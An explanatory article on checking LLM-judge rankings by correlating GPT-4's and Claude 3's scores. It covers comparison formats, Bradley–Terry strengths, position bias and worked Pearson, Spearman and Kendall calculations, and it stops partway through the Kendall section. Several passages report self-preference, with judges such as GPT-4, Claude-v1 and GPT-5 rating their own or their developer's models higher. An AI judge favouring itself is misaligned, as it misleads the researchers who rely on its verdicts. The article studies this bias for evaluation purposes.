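# Checking whether GPT-4 and Claude 3 rank models alike as judges: Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations and their limits

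## What a language-model judge does and why a second one is consulted

A language-model judge is a language model that scores or compares the answers of other models, called the evaluated models. Researchers use one when a task has no single right answer that a program could check, such as writing a travel article, playing a role or explaining something to a five-year-old, and when hiring people to read thousands of answers would cost too much. A verdict is the judge's output on one answer or one pair of answers, and the verdicts together produce a ranking of the evaluated models.

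In 2023 and 2024, the usual judge was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4. A ranking based on one judge's scores may partly reflect that judge's peculiarities, so a common check is to repeat the judging with another company's model, in 2024 often one of Anthropic's Claude 3 models, and correlate the two sets of scores. Correlations range from -1 to 1, and a value near 1 means that the two judges largely agree on how the evaluated models compare with one another.

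### From verdicts to a ranking

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, described two formats that are still in use. In the scoring format, the judge receives a question and one answer, writes a short explanation and ends with a rating from 1 to 10. In the comparison format, it receives a question and two answers, then names the better one or declares a tie. Both prompts list helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as factors to consider, but they don't specify weights, so the judge has to decide how much a factual slip should count against a fuller explanation.

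The prompt can also include a reference answer. Zheng and colleagues tested this on ten maths questions, showing GPT-4 each pair of answers in both orders. Under the default prompt, GPT-4 judged a wrong answer to be correct in 14 of 20 trials. When the prompt included a reference answer, which GPT-4 had worked out beforehand without seeing the candidate answers, it made this mistake in 3 of 20.

Scoring takes one verdict per answer, while comparing every model with every other takes 45 pairings for ten models and 190 for twenty. However, Zheng and colleagues expected absolute scores to fluctuate more than relative preferences when the judge changes, as it does when a second judge is consulted. Comparison is prone to position bias, a judge's tendency to prefer an answer because of its place in the prompt. The simplest remedy is to run each pair twice with the order swapped. Zheng and colleagues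 counted a win only when the same answer won both times, and treated a split as a tie.

The verdicts then have to be combined into one number per evaluated model. For scores, this can be the mean. MT-Bench, the question set that Zheng and colleagues built, has 80 questions with a follow-up each, so a model's result is the mean of 160 ratings. For comparisons, the obvious number is the win rate, the share of comparisons that a model wins, but this depends on the opponents.

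Suppose a judge compares model A with model B on 30 questions and prefers A on 20, then compares B with model C on 30 questions and prefers B on 20. A and C never meet. The win rates are 67% for A, 50% for B and 33% for C, but A earned its figure entirely against B, and C never had to face A. The Bradley–Terry model corrects for this. It gives each model a positive strength *s* and sets the probability that A beats B at

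*s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B)).

A program then searches for the strengths that make the observed verdicts most probable. Here strengths of 4, 2 and 1 for A, B and C fit exactly, because 4/(4+2) and 2/(2+1) both equal two thirds. For the missing pair, they predict that A would beat C in 4/(4+1), or 80%, of comparisons. Only the ratios matter, so 8, 4 and 2 would fit equally well.

Leaderboards often report such strengths on a logarithmic scale, where a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. In *DSArena* (2026), which ranks data-science agents by human votes, the leading model has 1,858.2 points and the runner-up has 1,725.1. This gap of 133.1 points means odds of about 2.15 to 1.

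*From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) presents Arena-Hard, a benchmark built from real user queries that combines several of these steps. Each evaluated model answers 500 prompts. The judge compares each answer with a fixed baseline model's answer on a five-step scale from much better to much worse. It judges every pair in both orders, which gives 1,000 verdicts per model. Li and colleagues fit a Bradley–Terry model to the verdicts and convert each model's estimated strength into a win rate against the baseline. The baseline scores 50 by construction, and a model that scores 60 should beat it about 60% of the time.

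### The models behind the names "GPT-4" and "Claude 3"

"GPT-4" in a 2024 paper can refer to any of several models. OpenAI released the original, GPT-4-0314, in March 2023 (Guzman, 2023, *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*). *Function calling and other API updates* (OpenAI, 2023) introduced GPT-4-0613 in June. In November, OpenAI launched GPT-4 Turbo as GPT-4-1106-preview, which was cheaper and accepted much longer prompts.

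The digits in a GPT-4 model's name identify its version, and versions can perform quite differently. OpenAI let developers pin a dated version because a newer one might do worse on some tasks even if most measures improved. Arena-Hard uses three versions in different roles. GPT-4-0314 is the baseline, GPT-4-1106-preview is the judge, and GPT-4-0613 is one of the evaluated models. GPT-4-0613 scores 37.9, well below the 50 of its predecessor, GPT-4-0314.

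Claude 3 is a family of three models of different sizes. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* describes Opus as the most capable, Sonnet as combining skill and speed, and Haiku as the fastest and cheapest. Opus and Sonnet were available the day they were announced, according to the announcement reprinted in AIwire's *Anthropic Introduces Claude 3 Model Family* (2024). Haiku came out nine days later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases affordable, high-speed Claude 3 Haiku model* (2024).

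| Model | Company | Released | Retired |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-0314 | OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 26 March 2026 |
| GPT-4-0613 | OpenAI | 13 June 2023 | 23 October 2026 |
| GPT-4-1106-preview | OpenAI | 6 November 2023 | 26 March 2026 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Anthropic | 4 March 2024 | 21 July 2025 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 4 March 2024 | 5 January 2026 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Anthropic | 13 March 2024 | 20 April 2026 |

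The retirement dates for the companies' own services come from OpenAI's *Deprecations* and Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. OpenAI's page also lists a second date for GPT-4-1106-preview, in October 2026, but a developer in the forum thread *Deprecation notice* pointed out that the model had already gone in March. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Opus but promised, in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, to keep it available to paying users of its chat site and, on request, to developers. OpenAI announced no such arrangement for the GPT-4 versions. Anyone can still recompute a correlation from the scores that researchers published in 2024. Adding a new evaluated model would require fresh verdicts from both judges, but GPT-4-1106-preview is gone from OpenAI's service and developers would have to request access to Claude 3 Opus.

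Researchers still compare judges, but they now use newer models than GPT-4 and Claude 3. Arena-Hard switched to GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5, according to SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto*. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1 in January 2027. *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, a test of visual reasoning from autumn 2026, used Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-terra and Gemini-3.6-flash as judges.

### How GPT-4 became the usual judge

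In a March 2023 blog post, the developers of Vicuna, an early open chatbot, used GPT-4 to grade answers. Other groups copied the idea before anyone had tested it systematically. Zheng and colleagues, several of whom had worked on Vicuna, then tested it. They collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on six models' answers to the MT-Bench questions. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, and two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties and inconsistent verdicts included, the figures drop to 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for guessing.

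The same paper contains an early comparison of an OpenAI judge with an Anthropic one. Zheng and colleagues showed each judge pairs of very similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65.0% of cases, while Claude-v1, Anthropic's model at the time, did so in 23.8%. Claude-v1 picked the first answer three times out of four. They also padded 23 answers by repeating a list in other words. Claude-v1 preferred the padded version in 91.3% of cases and GPT-4 in 8.7%.

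On ordinary answers the difference was smaller. In a sample of about 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between the answers of two anonymous models, Claude agreed with the user in 84% of the cases where neither the judge nor the user called a tie, and GPT-4 in 87%. But there were far fewer such cases for Claude (1,475) than for GPT-4 (1,944). GPT-4's advantage lay more in how often it picked a winner than in how often its picks matched the users' choices.

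GPT-4 became the default judge on reasonable grounds, but this meant it was scoring leaderboards that included OpenAI's own models. Zheng and colleagues had looked for self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own answers, or those of its company's models, too highly. Compared with human voters, GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate, and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. With so little data, Zheng and colleagues could not tell whether the bias was real.

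LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* offers weak evidence that GPT-4 favours OpenAI's models. GPT-4's grading on MT-Bench put OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo just ahead of Claude-v1, by 7.94 to 7.90, while human votes in the Arena put Claude-v1 ahead, by 1,178 rating points to 1,130. Human votes also placed the smaller Claude-instant-v1 above GPT-3.5-turbo, where GPT-4 had it below. The evidence is weak because a gap of 0.04 on a ten-point scale could easily be noise, and Arena users were voting on answers to their own questions rather than those of MT-Bench. Still, self-preference would produce the same pattern, and a table with GPT-4 as its only model judge cannot rule it out.

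### What a second judge could show

By April 2024, Claude 3 Opus was a plausible alternative to GPT-4 as a judge. Li and colleagues described it and GPT-4-1106-preview as the two strongest models, and published the Arena-Hard scores that each gave to nine models. They noted possible self-bias here too, with the Claude judge preferring Claude answers. Self-bias remains a reason to consult a second judge. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether AI agents refrain from acting when they should, used GPT-5.4 as the judge and also evaluated it. To see whether GPT-5.4's verdicts depended on which developer's model had written the answer, the researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight model GLM-5 judge the answers of three models again with the same prompt.

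Rerunning an evaluation with a second judge can provide evidence about three easily confused claims: that the ranking does not depend on the choice of judge, that the two judges give the same verdicts, and that the ranking is correct.

A correlation between two lists of model scores bears most directly on whether the ranking depends on the judge, but it can be high even when the judges disagree about which model is best. *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging* (2026) ranked models by how well their verdicts matched those of a reference judge, first using GPT-6.1-Sol as the reference and then Claude Sonnet 5.5. The Spearman correlation, which compares ranks and ignores the size of the scores, was 0.99 between the two rankings. Gemini-3.8-Flash came first under the GPT reference, while two GPT models tied for first under the Claude reference.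 The margin under the Claude reference was only 0.01, so the change may mean little, but it would matter to a reader who wanted to know only which model was best.

A high correlation between two judges' rankings does not establish that they agree on individual verdicts. *ComplexIF* (2026), a benchmark of instruction-following, included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 among its judges. These two ranked 14 models almost identically, with a Spearman correlation of 0.981. They agreed on 94.5% of the individual items that needed a judge, but about 90% of such items pass whichever judge is used, so chance alone would produce agreement on about 85%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance as a share of the maximum possible, was 0.638, or roughly 9.5 of the 15 percentage points above chance. The rankings can still match because disagreements on single items can cancel out when a model's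 score combines hundreds of items.

The scores themselves can differ a great deal while the order holds. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026), three judges and a human annotator rated 73 claims from three AI research systems on a scale from 1 to 5. The mean ratings were:

| Rater | Luna | DR Tulu | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 1.96 | 2.16 | 2.71 |
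| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 2.60 | 3.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.33 | 2.96 | 3.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.88 | 3.32 | 4.42 |

The systems are in the same order in every row. But Claude Sonnet 4.5's lowest mean is above the annotator's highest, and it matched the annotator's rating exactly on only 19% of the claims, compared with 56% for GPT-5. Any of these judges would be safe for a paper that reported only the order, but not for one that reported a system's average as a finding.

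Agreement between two judges cannot establish that their ranking is correct. There was a hint of this in the 2023 Arena votes, where GPT-4 and Claude agreed with each other 95% of the time when neither called a tie, more often than either agreed with the people. Testing correctness requires an outside standard, such as problems with known solutions or a human reference, meaning a ranking or set of labels from people. *DSArena*, for example, gets a human reference by fitting a Bradley–Terry leaderboard to human votes, and it fits a separate leaderboard to each judge's votes on the same 500 comparisons.

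The gap between two judges also depends on the labels they are compared with. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared the verdicts of 21 judges with the labels of three benchmarks. On MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences, GPT-4o, a 2024 successor of GPT-4, had a kappa of 0.451, not far below the 0.511 of the best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro. On JudgeBench, where the labels mark the objectively correct answer, GPT-4o scored 0.309 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.841.

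*AgentAbstain* compared its judges with human labels as well as with each other. GPT-5.4's verdicts matched those of the other judges in 91.9 to 96.9% of cases, and all the judges ranked GPT-5.5 third of the three models, so there was no sign that GPT-5.4 favoured its own family. The top two models did change places under Claude Haiku 4.5, but the paper treated them as statistically tied. Had the gap been wider, the judges' scores alone would not have shown which judge to believe. The human labels gave a way to choose, since GPT-5.4 matched the human majority on 97.1% of 277 labelled answers and Haiku on 87.7%.

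## Setting up the comparison: what to hold fixed and what to correlate

A researcher can correlate GPT-4's and Claude 3's verdicts in two ways. An answer-level correlation has one data point per answer, consisting of the two judges' scores for it. A model-level correlation has one data point per evaluated model, consisting of the two judges' overall scores for it. Both correlations will also reflect any difference between the two judging runs besides the judge. If GPT-4 and Claude 3 saw different answers, for example, a low correlation may come from the answers rather than the judges.

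### What to hold fixed

Both judges should score the same answers, word for word. A language model can answer a question well on one attempt and badly on the next, so fresh answers for the second judge would tend to lower a model-level correlation and would make an answer-level one impossible. *MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025) gives a sense of the size of this effect. In this benchmark, 12 models act as therapists in conversations with a patient simulated by a language model, and a judge scores each conversation from 1 to 6 on five criteria. When the patient was changed from Claude Haiku 4.5 to GPT-5, which made every conversation new, nine of the 66 pairs of models changed order, even though Claude Sonnet 4.5 remained the judge. Keeping the original patient and changing the judge to Gemini 2.5 Pro also reversed nine pairs.

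The judging prompt should be the same too, including any scoring guide, worked examples or reference answer. Pombal and colleagues added a rule against long turns to the judge's prompt. Every model's mean score fell, by 0.09 to 0.62 points, and one Qwen model dropped behind two Gemma models it had beaten. If only one of two judges had received this rule, the change would have looked like a disagreement between them.

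A detailed prompt probably raises the correlation between the two judges, since it leaves each less to decide. *Prometheus 2* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024), a paper about open models trained as judges, compares GPT-4-1106-preview's scores with human scores using Pearson's r, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. Adding a reference answer raised r from 0.616 to 0.679 on one benchmark and from 0.554 to 0.599 on another. This evidence is indirect because it compares a judge with people, but two judges that both move closer to the same people will usually move closer to each other.

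When the judges compare pairs of answers, each judge should see every pair in both orders. With only one order, position bias can raise or lower an answer-level correlation. If both judges favour the first answer, they will agree on some verdicts regardless of quality, and if only one does, they will disagree more. Random ordering removes most of this effect from a model-level correlation, because each model comes first about half the time, but it leaves noise in the individual verdicts.

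Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested how much swapping the order of the answers helps. They looked for non-transitive preferences, such as a judge preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. With GPT-4-1106-preview as judge, averaging over both orders produced 17 to 44% fewer non-transitive preferences than picking one order at random. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, it produced slightly more. The order of the answers had swayed that judge on more than 96% of the instructions, and averaging often left it close to undecided. Swapping can reveal a preference hidden by position bias, but GPT-3.5-Turbo often seems to have had no underlying preference.

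The scoring format matters even for a single judge. Kim and colleagues took pairs of answers for which people had already picked the better one, and had each judge either compare the two directly or score each one separately from 1 to 5. On the Auto-J Eval benchmark, GPT-4-1106-preview agreed with the human choice in 83.1% of pairs when comparing and 54.3% when scoring. Claude 3 Opus agreed in 82.9% and 61.0%. Part of the drop probably comes from equal scores, which counted as wrong. The judges were nearly tied when comparing, but scoring put them about seven points apart. Correlating one judge's scores with the other's comparisons would therefore mix a difference in format with a difference in judgement.

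Both sets of verdicts should then go through the same calculation. AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares each model with a fixed opponent, can report either raw win rates or win rates statistically corrected for the judge's bias toward long answers. Xu and colleagues found that, for 20 models, the Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena's human ranking was 0.814 for the raw win rates and 0.950 for the corrected ones. Comparing one judge's raw rates with another's corrected rates could therefore make the judges seem to agree less than they do.

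Choosing between win rates and Bradley–Terry strengths makes less difference if every model faces the same single opponent. If we set the opponent's strength to 1, a model with win rate *w* has strength *w*/(1 − *w*), so win rates of 50%, 75% and 90% become strengths of 1, 3 and 9. The order stays the same, so rank correlations do too. Pearson's r can change because it depends on spacing, and on a logarithmic scale the step from 75% to 90% is now as large as the step from 50% to 75%.

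The same rule for ties should apply to both judges. Counting a tie as half a win for each side keeps every pair in the data. Dropping ties usually raises agreement, because it removes the close cases on which judges are most likely to differ. Kim and colleagues found that GPT-4-1106-preview matched human verdicts on MT-Bench answers 60.4% of the time with ties included and 79.9% without them. For Claude 3 Opus, the figures were 55.4% and 77.7%. The version with ties also used separate scores to detect them, so the gap is not due to ties alone. Xu and colleagues found that allowing ties increased both position bias and non-transitive preferences, which is a reason to forbid them.

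A judge may also refuse to give a verdict, or reply without a readable score. Kim and colleagues reran the weaker open judges until a score appeared, which they considered impractical for regular use. A simpler rule is to drop the answer for both judges, so that their averages cover the same questions, and report how many answers were dropped. When an evaluated model declines a risky request, one judge may reward the refusal while the other treats it as a failure, so the judging prompt should specify how to score refusals.

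The last choice is whether to include models from the judges' own companies. In *MindEval*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 as judges put six of the 66 pairs of models in opposite orders. All six pairs include at least one of the three models from Anthropic or OpenAI, and the judges rank the other nine models identically. Both results are needed, because the full list shows how far a reader can trust the whole leaderboard, and comparing it with the shorter one shows which models the judges disagree about. A paper that reported only the shorter list would leave out the comparisons for which a second judge is most useful.

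### Answer by answer or model by model

The choice with the largest effect is usually the level of the correlation. In this invented example, two judges score four models' answers to the same three questions:

| Model | First judge's scores | Mean | Second judge's scores | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 7, 8 | 8 | 8, 9, 7 | 8 |
| B | 8, 6, 7 | 7 | 6, 7, 8 | 7 |
| C | 5, 7, 6 | 6 | 7, 6, 5 | 6 |
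| D | 4, 6, 5 | 5 | 5, 4, 6 | 5 |

The answer-level correlation uses 12 points, starting with (9, 8), (7, 9) and (8, 7). Pearson's r for these is 0.48. The model-level correlation uses only the four pairs of means, (8, 8), (7, 7), (6, 6) and (5, 5), and is exactly 1. The judges disagree about which of model A's answers was its best, but such disagreements cancel out in the averages.

The answer-level correlation can also be higher than the model-level correlation. Suppose three models answer an easy, a medium and a hard question. The first judge gives 10, 7 and 4 to model A, 9, 6 and 3 to model B, and 8, 5 and 2 to model C. The second judge gives the same scores to B but swaps those of A and C. The answer-level correlation is 0.80, because both judges give high scores on the easy question and low ones on the hard question. The model-level correlation is −1, because the judges rank the models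 in opposite orders. Calculating the correlation separately for each question would reveal this disagreement, since it is −1 on all three.

The right level depends on how the verdicts will be used. Someone who relies on single verdicts, for instance to pick the better of two answers as training data, needs the answer-level correlation, while someone reading a leaderboard needs the model-level one. A paper may report only one of them, and readers can easily mistake it for the other if the paper says only that "the judges' scores correlate at 0.7".

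Kim, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *The BiGGen Bench*, report figures at both levels, though they compare judges with people rather than with each other. Their benchmark has 765 prompts, each with its own scoring guide. These are Pearson correlations for three judges:

| Judge | With human scores, per answer | With Chatbot Arena, per model (42 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Prometheus-2 8x7B | 0.471 | 0.879 |
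| Prometheus-2-BGB 8x7B | 0.577 | 0.907 |
| GPT-4-Turbo-2024-04-09 | 0.623 | 0.909 |

The human references differ between the columns, so averaging does not explain the whole gap. Still, citing 0.909 as evidence that GPT-4's individual verdicts are reliable would badly overstate their reliability. The model-level figures are also nearly the same for judges that differ clearly on individual answers.

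### The published figures for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus

*Prometheus 2* reports Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations between GPT-4-1106-preview and Claude 3 Opus. When there are no ties, Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that both judges put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders.

| Benchmark | Verdicts per judge | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
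| Vicuna Bench | 320 | 0.694 | 0.659 | 0.553 |
| MT-Bench | 320 | 0.717 | 0.721 | 0.590 |
| FLASK | 2,000 | 0.736 | 0.729 | 0.609 |

These are answer-level correlations. Each judge scored answers from 1 to 5 using a reference answer and a scoring guide, which probably made agreement more likely. The answers came from four 2023 chatbots per benchmark, such as Vicuna-13B and GPT-3.5-Turbo, all weak by later standards. The judges date from 2024, so the table is best read as a historical record. Four models make only six pairs, so even a model-level correlation from the same data would have been weak evidence about rankings.

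Some of the disagreement arises because each judge scores the same answers differently from run to run. Kim and colleagues ran each judge three times on the same answers and calculated Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. On Vicuna Bench, alpha was 0.737 for GPT-4-1106-preview and 0.828 for Claude 3 Opus. On FLASK, it was 0.836 and 0.898. Alpha and Pearson's r are different measures, but a correlation of about 0.7 between the judges looks less poor when GPT-4's own scores vary this much between runs. On FLASK, the judges' scores also correlated more strongly with each other than with human scores, for which the correlation was 0.679 for GPT-4 and 0.573 for Claude.

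Raschka's *Score Correlation Analysis*, a notebook accompanying a book on building language models, copies the same table, so its GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus figures are not a second measurement. The notebook adds a new comparison of GPT-4 with the much smaller Llama 3 8B, which gave a Pearson correlation of 0.805, a Spearman of 0.698 and a Kendall of 0.573. This comparison appears to cover the answers of only one evaluated model, so it can't be used to calculate a model-level correlation.

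*The BiGGen Bench* also used both judges. Its main table lists average Pearson correlations with human scores of 0.597 for GPT-4-1106-preview and 0.578 for Claude 3 Opus. These correlations barely limit how well the judges could agree with each other, because two sets of scores that correlate with a third at 0.597 and 0.578 could have any correlation with each other from −0.31 to almost 1. The individual ratings are public, and AIMS's *BiGGen-Bench* page says the release covers 76,555 answers from 103 models. If the ratings from both judges are complete, anyone could calculate the correlation between the judges at both levels, with far more models than *Prometheus 2* had.

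### Both levels for three newer judges

*MindEval* allows a comparison of the two levels for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its tables of agreement between judges hold a different measure in each half. The entries below the diagonal are Kendall's tau across individual conversations. The entries above it are the share of cases in which two judges put a pair of models in the same order for the same simulated patient. Neither measure is a model-level correlation, but the models' published mean scores are enough to calculate one.

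| Judges | Tau, per conversation | Share of pairs in the same order, per patient | Tau, per model (12 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 | 0.551 | 0.912 | 0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.534 | 0.860 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.492 | 0.842 | 0.67 |

Agreement is higher per model than per conversation for every pair of judges. Averaging is only part of the reason for the gap. The first two columns appear to use a smaller set of conversations, which psychologists also rated and in which only three models played the therapist.

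The middle column is the most likely to mislead, because guessing would give a share of 0.5 but a tau of 0. Without ties, tau is twice the share minus 1. Pombal and colleagues also report their model-level results as shares, with 0.909 for Claude and GPT-5, and describe this measure as equivalent to Kendall's tau. The two measures carry the same information, but a share of 0.909 corresponds to a tau of 0.818.

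The model-level figures are also compatible with large disagreements about single models. GPT-5 ranked itself first, while Claude ranked it fourth and Gemini ranked it eighth. GPT-5 placed itself higher than Claude did in 72% of conversations, and 1.58 places higher on average across all conversations. Gemini placed itself higher than Claude did in only 20% of conversations, and slightly lower on average. These results fit self-preference by GPT-5, but Claude and Gemini could also be undervaluing its style.

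### Choosing a fixed opponent

When a benchmark uses a fixed opponent, as Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval do, both judges must use the same one, because the choice of opponent can affect the ranking about as much as the choice of judge.

Using a single opponent assumes that preferences are transitive, so a judge that prefers A to the opponent and the opponent to B should also prefer A to B. Xu and colleagues tested this on AlpacaEval with GPT-4-1106-preview as judge. Its preferences were non-transitive on 4.0% of instructions for three models of clearly different quality, and on 8.5% for three of similar quality. Averaging over all instructions removed the non-transitive rankings, but the win rates were still inconsistent. GPT-4 Turbo won 50% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4 Turbo should therefore have won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%.

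Small mismatches like this can reorder models that are close together. Xu and colleagues used each of their 20 models in turn as the fixed opponent, which gave 20 rankings. Only 20% of the models had the same rank in all of them, and pairs of rankings agreed on 61% of positions on average. Matching exact positions is a strict test, since a model that climbs three places also shifts the three it passes.

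They then compared all pairs of models and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the results. With the correction for length, this raised Kendall's tau with Chatbot Arena from 0.821 to 0.863. For 20 models, that means the number of reversed pairs fell from 17 to 13 out of 190, a modest gain for nearly ten times as many comparisons.

In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) used each of 22 models in turn as the common opponent on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0, and compared the resulting rankings with one based on all pairs. With DeepSeek-v3 as the judge, the closest match came from using Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranked model, with a tau of 0.957. The worst came from using o3, the strongest of the 22, with a tau of 0.818. Using Gemma reversed the order of five of the 231 pairs of models, while using o3 reversed 21. Weak opponents also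 did badly. Agreement with human rankings was much lower for every opponent, ranging from 0.324 with o3 to 0.581 with Qwen3 32B.

A very strong opponent wins almost regardless of whom it faces. OpenAI's o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and a prompt on which all the other models lose doesn't help rank them. This could also distort a comparison between judges. GPT-4 and Claude 3 would agree on a large share of verdicts just because both picked the opponent, while their rankings of the other models would depend on the few remaining prompts.

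Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore recommend using a middling opponent, or comparing all pairs when there are no more than three models. Even with a good opponent, many prompts are uninformative. Suppose one model does better than another on 55% of the prompts where their results against the opponent differ. Detecting this reliably would take about 1,370 prompts with o3 as the opponent and about 1,010 with o3 Mini, the most informative opponent, but the benchmark has only 750.

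## Computing Pearson, Spearman and Kendall on the scores of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus

In April 2024, Li and colleagues published Arena-Hard scores for nine models under two judges, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The dataset is small enough to work through by hand. Pearson's r between the two sets of scores is 0.85, Spearman's rho is 0.68 and Kendall's tau is 0.50. The agreement could seem strong or mediocre depending on which coefficient a reader sees, so it helps to know how each is calculated.

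### The nine models and their scores

Arena-Hard's 500 prompts come from about 200,000 queries that people typed into Chatbot Arena. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations and non-English queries, then sorted the rest into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo counted how many of seven qualities each prompt had, such as specificity, complexity and a need for expert knowledge. The final set has two prompts from each of 250 highly rated topics. Most are well-defined technical problems, so the scores are weak evidence of how the judges would compare on poems or small talk.

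The judge writes its own answer to each prompt, then compares the evaluated model's answer with that of a fixed opponent, GPT-4-0314. A heavy loss lowers a model's score more than a narrow one. The scores below are estimated win rates against GPT-4-0314, in percent.

| Evaluated model | Score from GPT-4-1106-preview | Score from Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-0125-preview | 78.0 | 76.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60.4 | 71.8 |
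| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46.8 | 63.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 41.5 | 56.1 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 37.9 | 30.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-0613 | 24.8 | 34.7 |
| Mixtral | 23.4 | 34.8 |
| Yi-34B | 23.1 | 46.6 |
| Starling-7B | 23.0 | 45.0 |

GPT-4-0125-preview is a later version of GPT-4 Turbo than the judge. The last three are open models from other developers.

The original table labels the Mixtral row "mixtral-8x22b", which is probably a mistake. On the main leaderboard, which uses the same GPT-4 judge, Mixtral-8x22B scores 36.4, and it is the smaller Mixtral-8x7B that scores 23.4. The later paper gives the same two scores. If only the label is wrong, the correlations are unaffected.

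The coefficients here are new calculations from Li and colleagues' table, because they did not publish a correlation between the two judges' scores. They published a "soft agreement" rate of 80%, the share of individual verdicts on which the judges were at most one step apart on the five-step scale. This measure is generous, since two judges who picked steps at random would softly agree 52% of the time.

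### Pearson's r

The formula for Pearson's r is

*r* = Σ(*x* − *x̄*)(*y* − *ȳ*) / √[Σ(*x* − *x̄*)² × Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²].

Here *x* is a model's score from GPT-4 and *y* is its score from Claude 3 Opus. *x̄* and *ȳ* are the judges' mean scores over all nine models, and Σ means the sum over those models. The numerator is large and positive when the models that score far above average with one judge also do so with the other. The denominator scales the result to between −1 and 1.

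The means are 39.88 for GPT-4 and 51.06 for Claude. The second and third columns of this table show the scores minus these means, and the other columns show the products and squares of those differences.

| Model | *x* − *x̄* | *y* − *ȳ* | Product | (*x* − *x̄*)² | (*y* − *ȳ*)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-0125-preview | 38.12 | 25.24 | 962.4 | 1,453.3 | 637.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 20.52 | 20.74 | 425.7 | 421.2 | 430.3 |
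| Claude 3 Sonnet | 6.92 | 12.54 | 86.8 | 47.9 | 157.4 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1.62 | 5.04 | 8.2 | 2.6 | 25.4 |
| GPT-4-0613 | −1.98 | −20.46 | 40.5 | 3.9 | 418.4 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-0613 | −15.08 | −16.36 | 246.6 | 227.3 | 267.5 |
| Mixtral | −16.48 | −16.26 | 267.9 | 271.5 | 264.2 |
| Yi-34B | −16.78 | −4.46 | 74.8 | 281.5 | 19.9 |
| Starling-7B | −16.88 | −6.06 | 102.2 | 284.9 | 36.7 |
| Sum (before rounding) | | | 2,215.0 | 2,994.1 | 2,257.1 |

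So *r* = 2,215.0 / √(2,994.1 × 2,257.1) = 2,215.0 / 2,599.6 = 0.852.

Every product is positive because both judges score the same four models above their own averages and the same five below. GPT-4-0125-preview and Claude 3 Opus together account for 63% of the sum of products.

### Spearman's rho

The psychologist Charles Spearman introduced rho in 1904. It is Pearson's r calculated on ranks instead of scores. When no two models are tied, the calculation reduces to

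*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)],

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's ranks under the two judges.

Both judges rank GPT-4-0125-preview first, followed by the three Claude models in the same order, so *d* is 0 for these four. Their rankings of the other models agree less.

| Model | Rank from GPT-4 | Rank from Claude | *d* | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
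| GPT-4-0613 | 5 | 9 | −4 | 16 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-0613 | 6 | 8 | −2 | 4 |
| Mixtral | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Yi-34B | 8 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Starling-7B | 9 | 6 | 3 | 9 |

The squares add up to 38. With nine models, *n*(*n*² − 1) is 9 × 80 = 720, so *ρ* = 1 − 228/720 = 0.683.

### Kendall's tau

Maurice Kendall, a statistician, proposed tau in 1938. Without ties, the formula is

*τ* = (*C* − *D*) / [*n*(*n* − 1)/2],

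where *C* is the number of pairs in the same order, *D* is the number of reversed pairs, and the bottom of the fraction is the total number of pairs.

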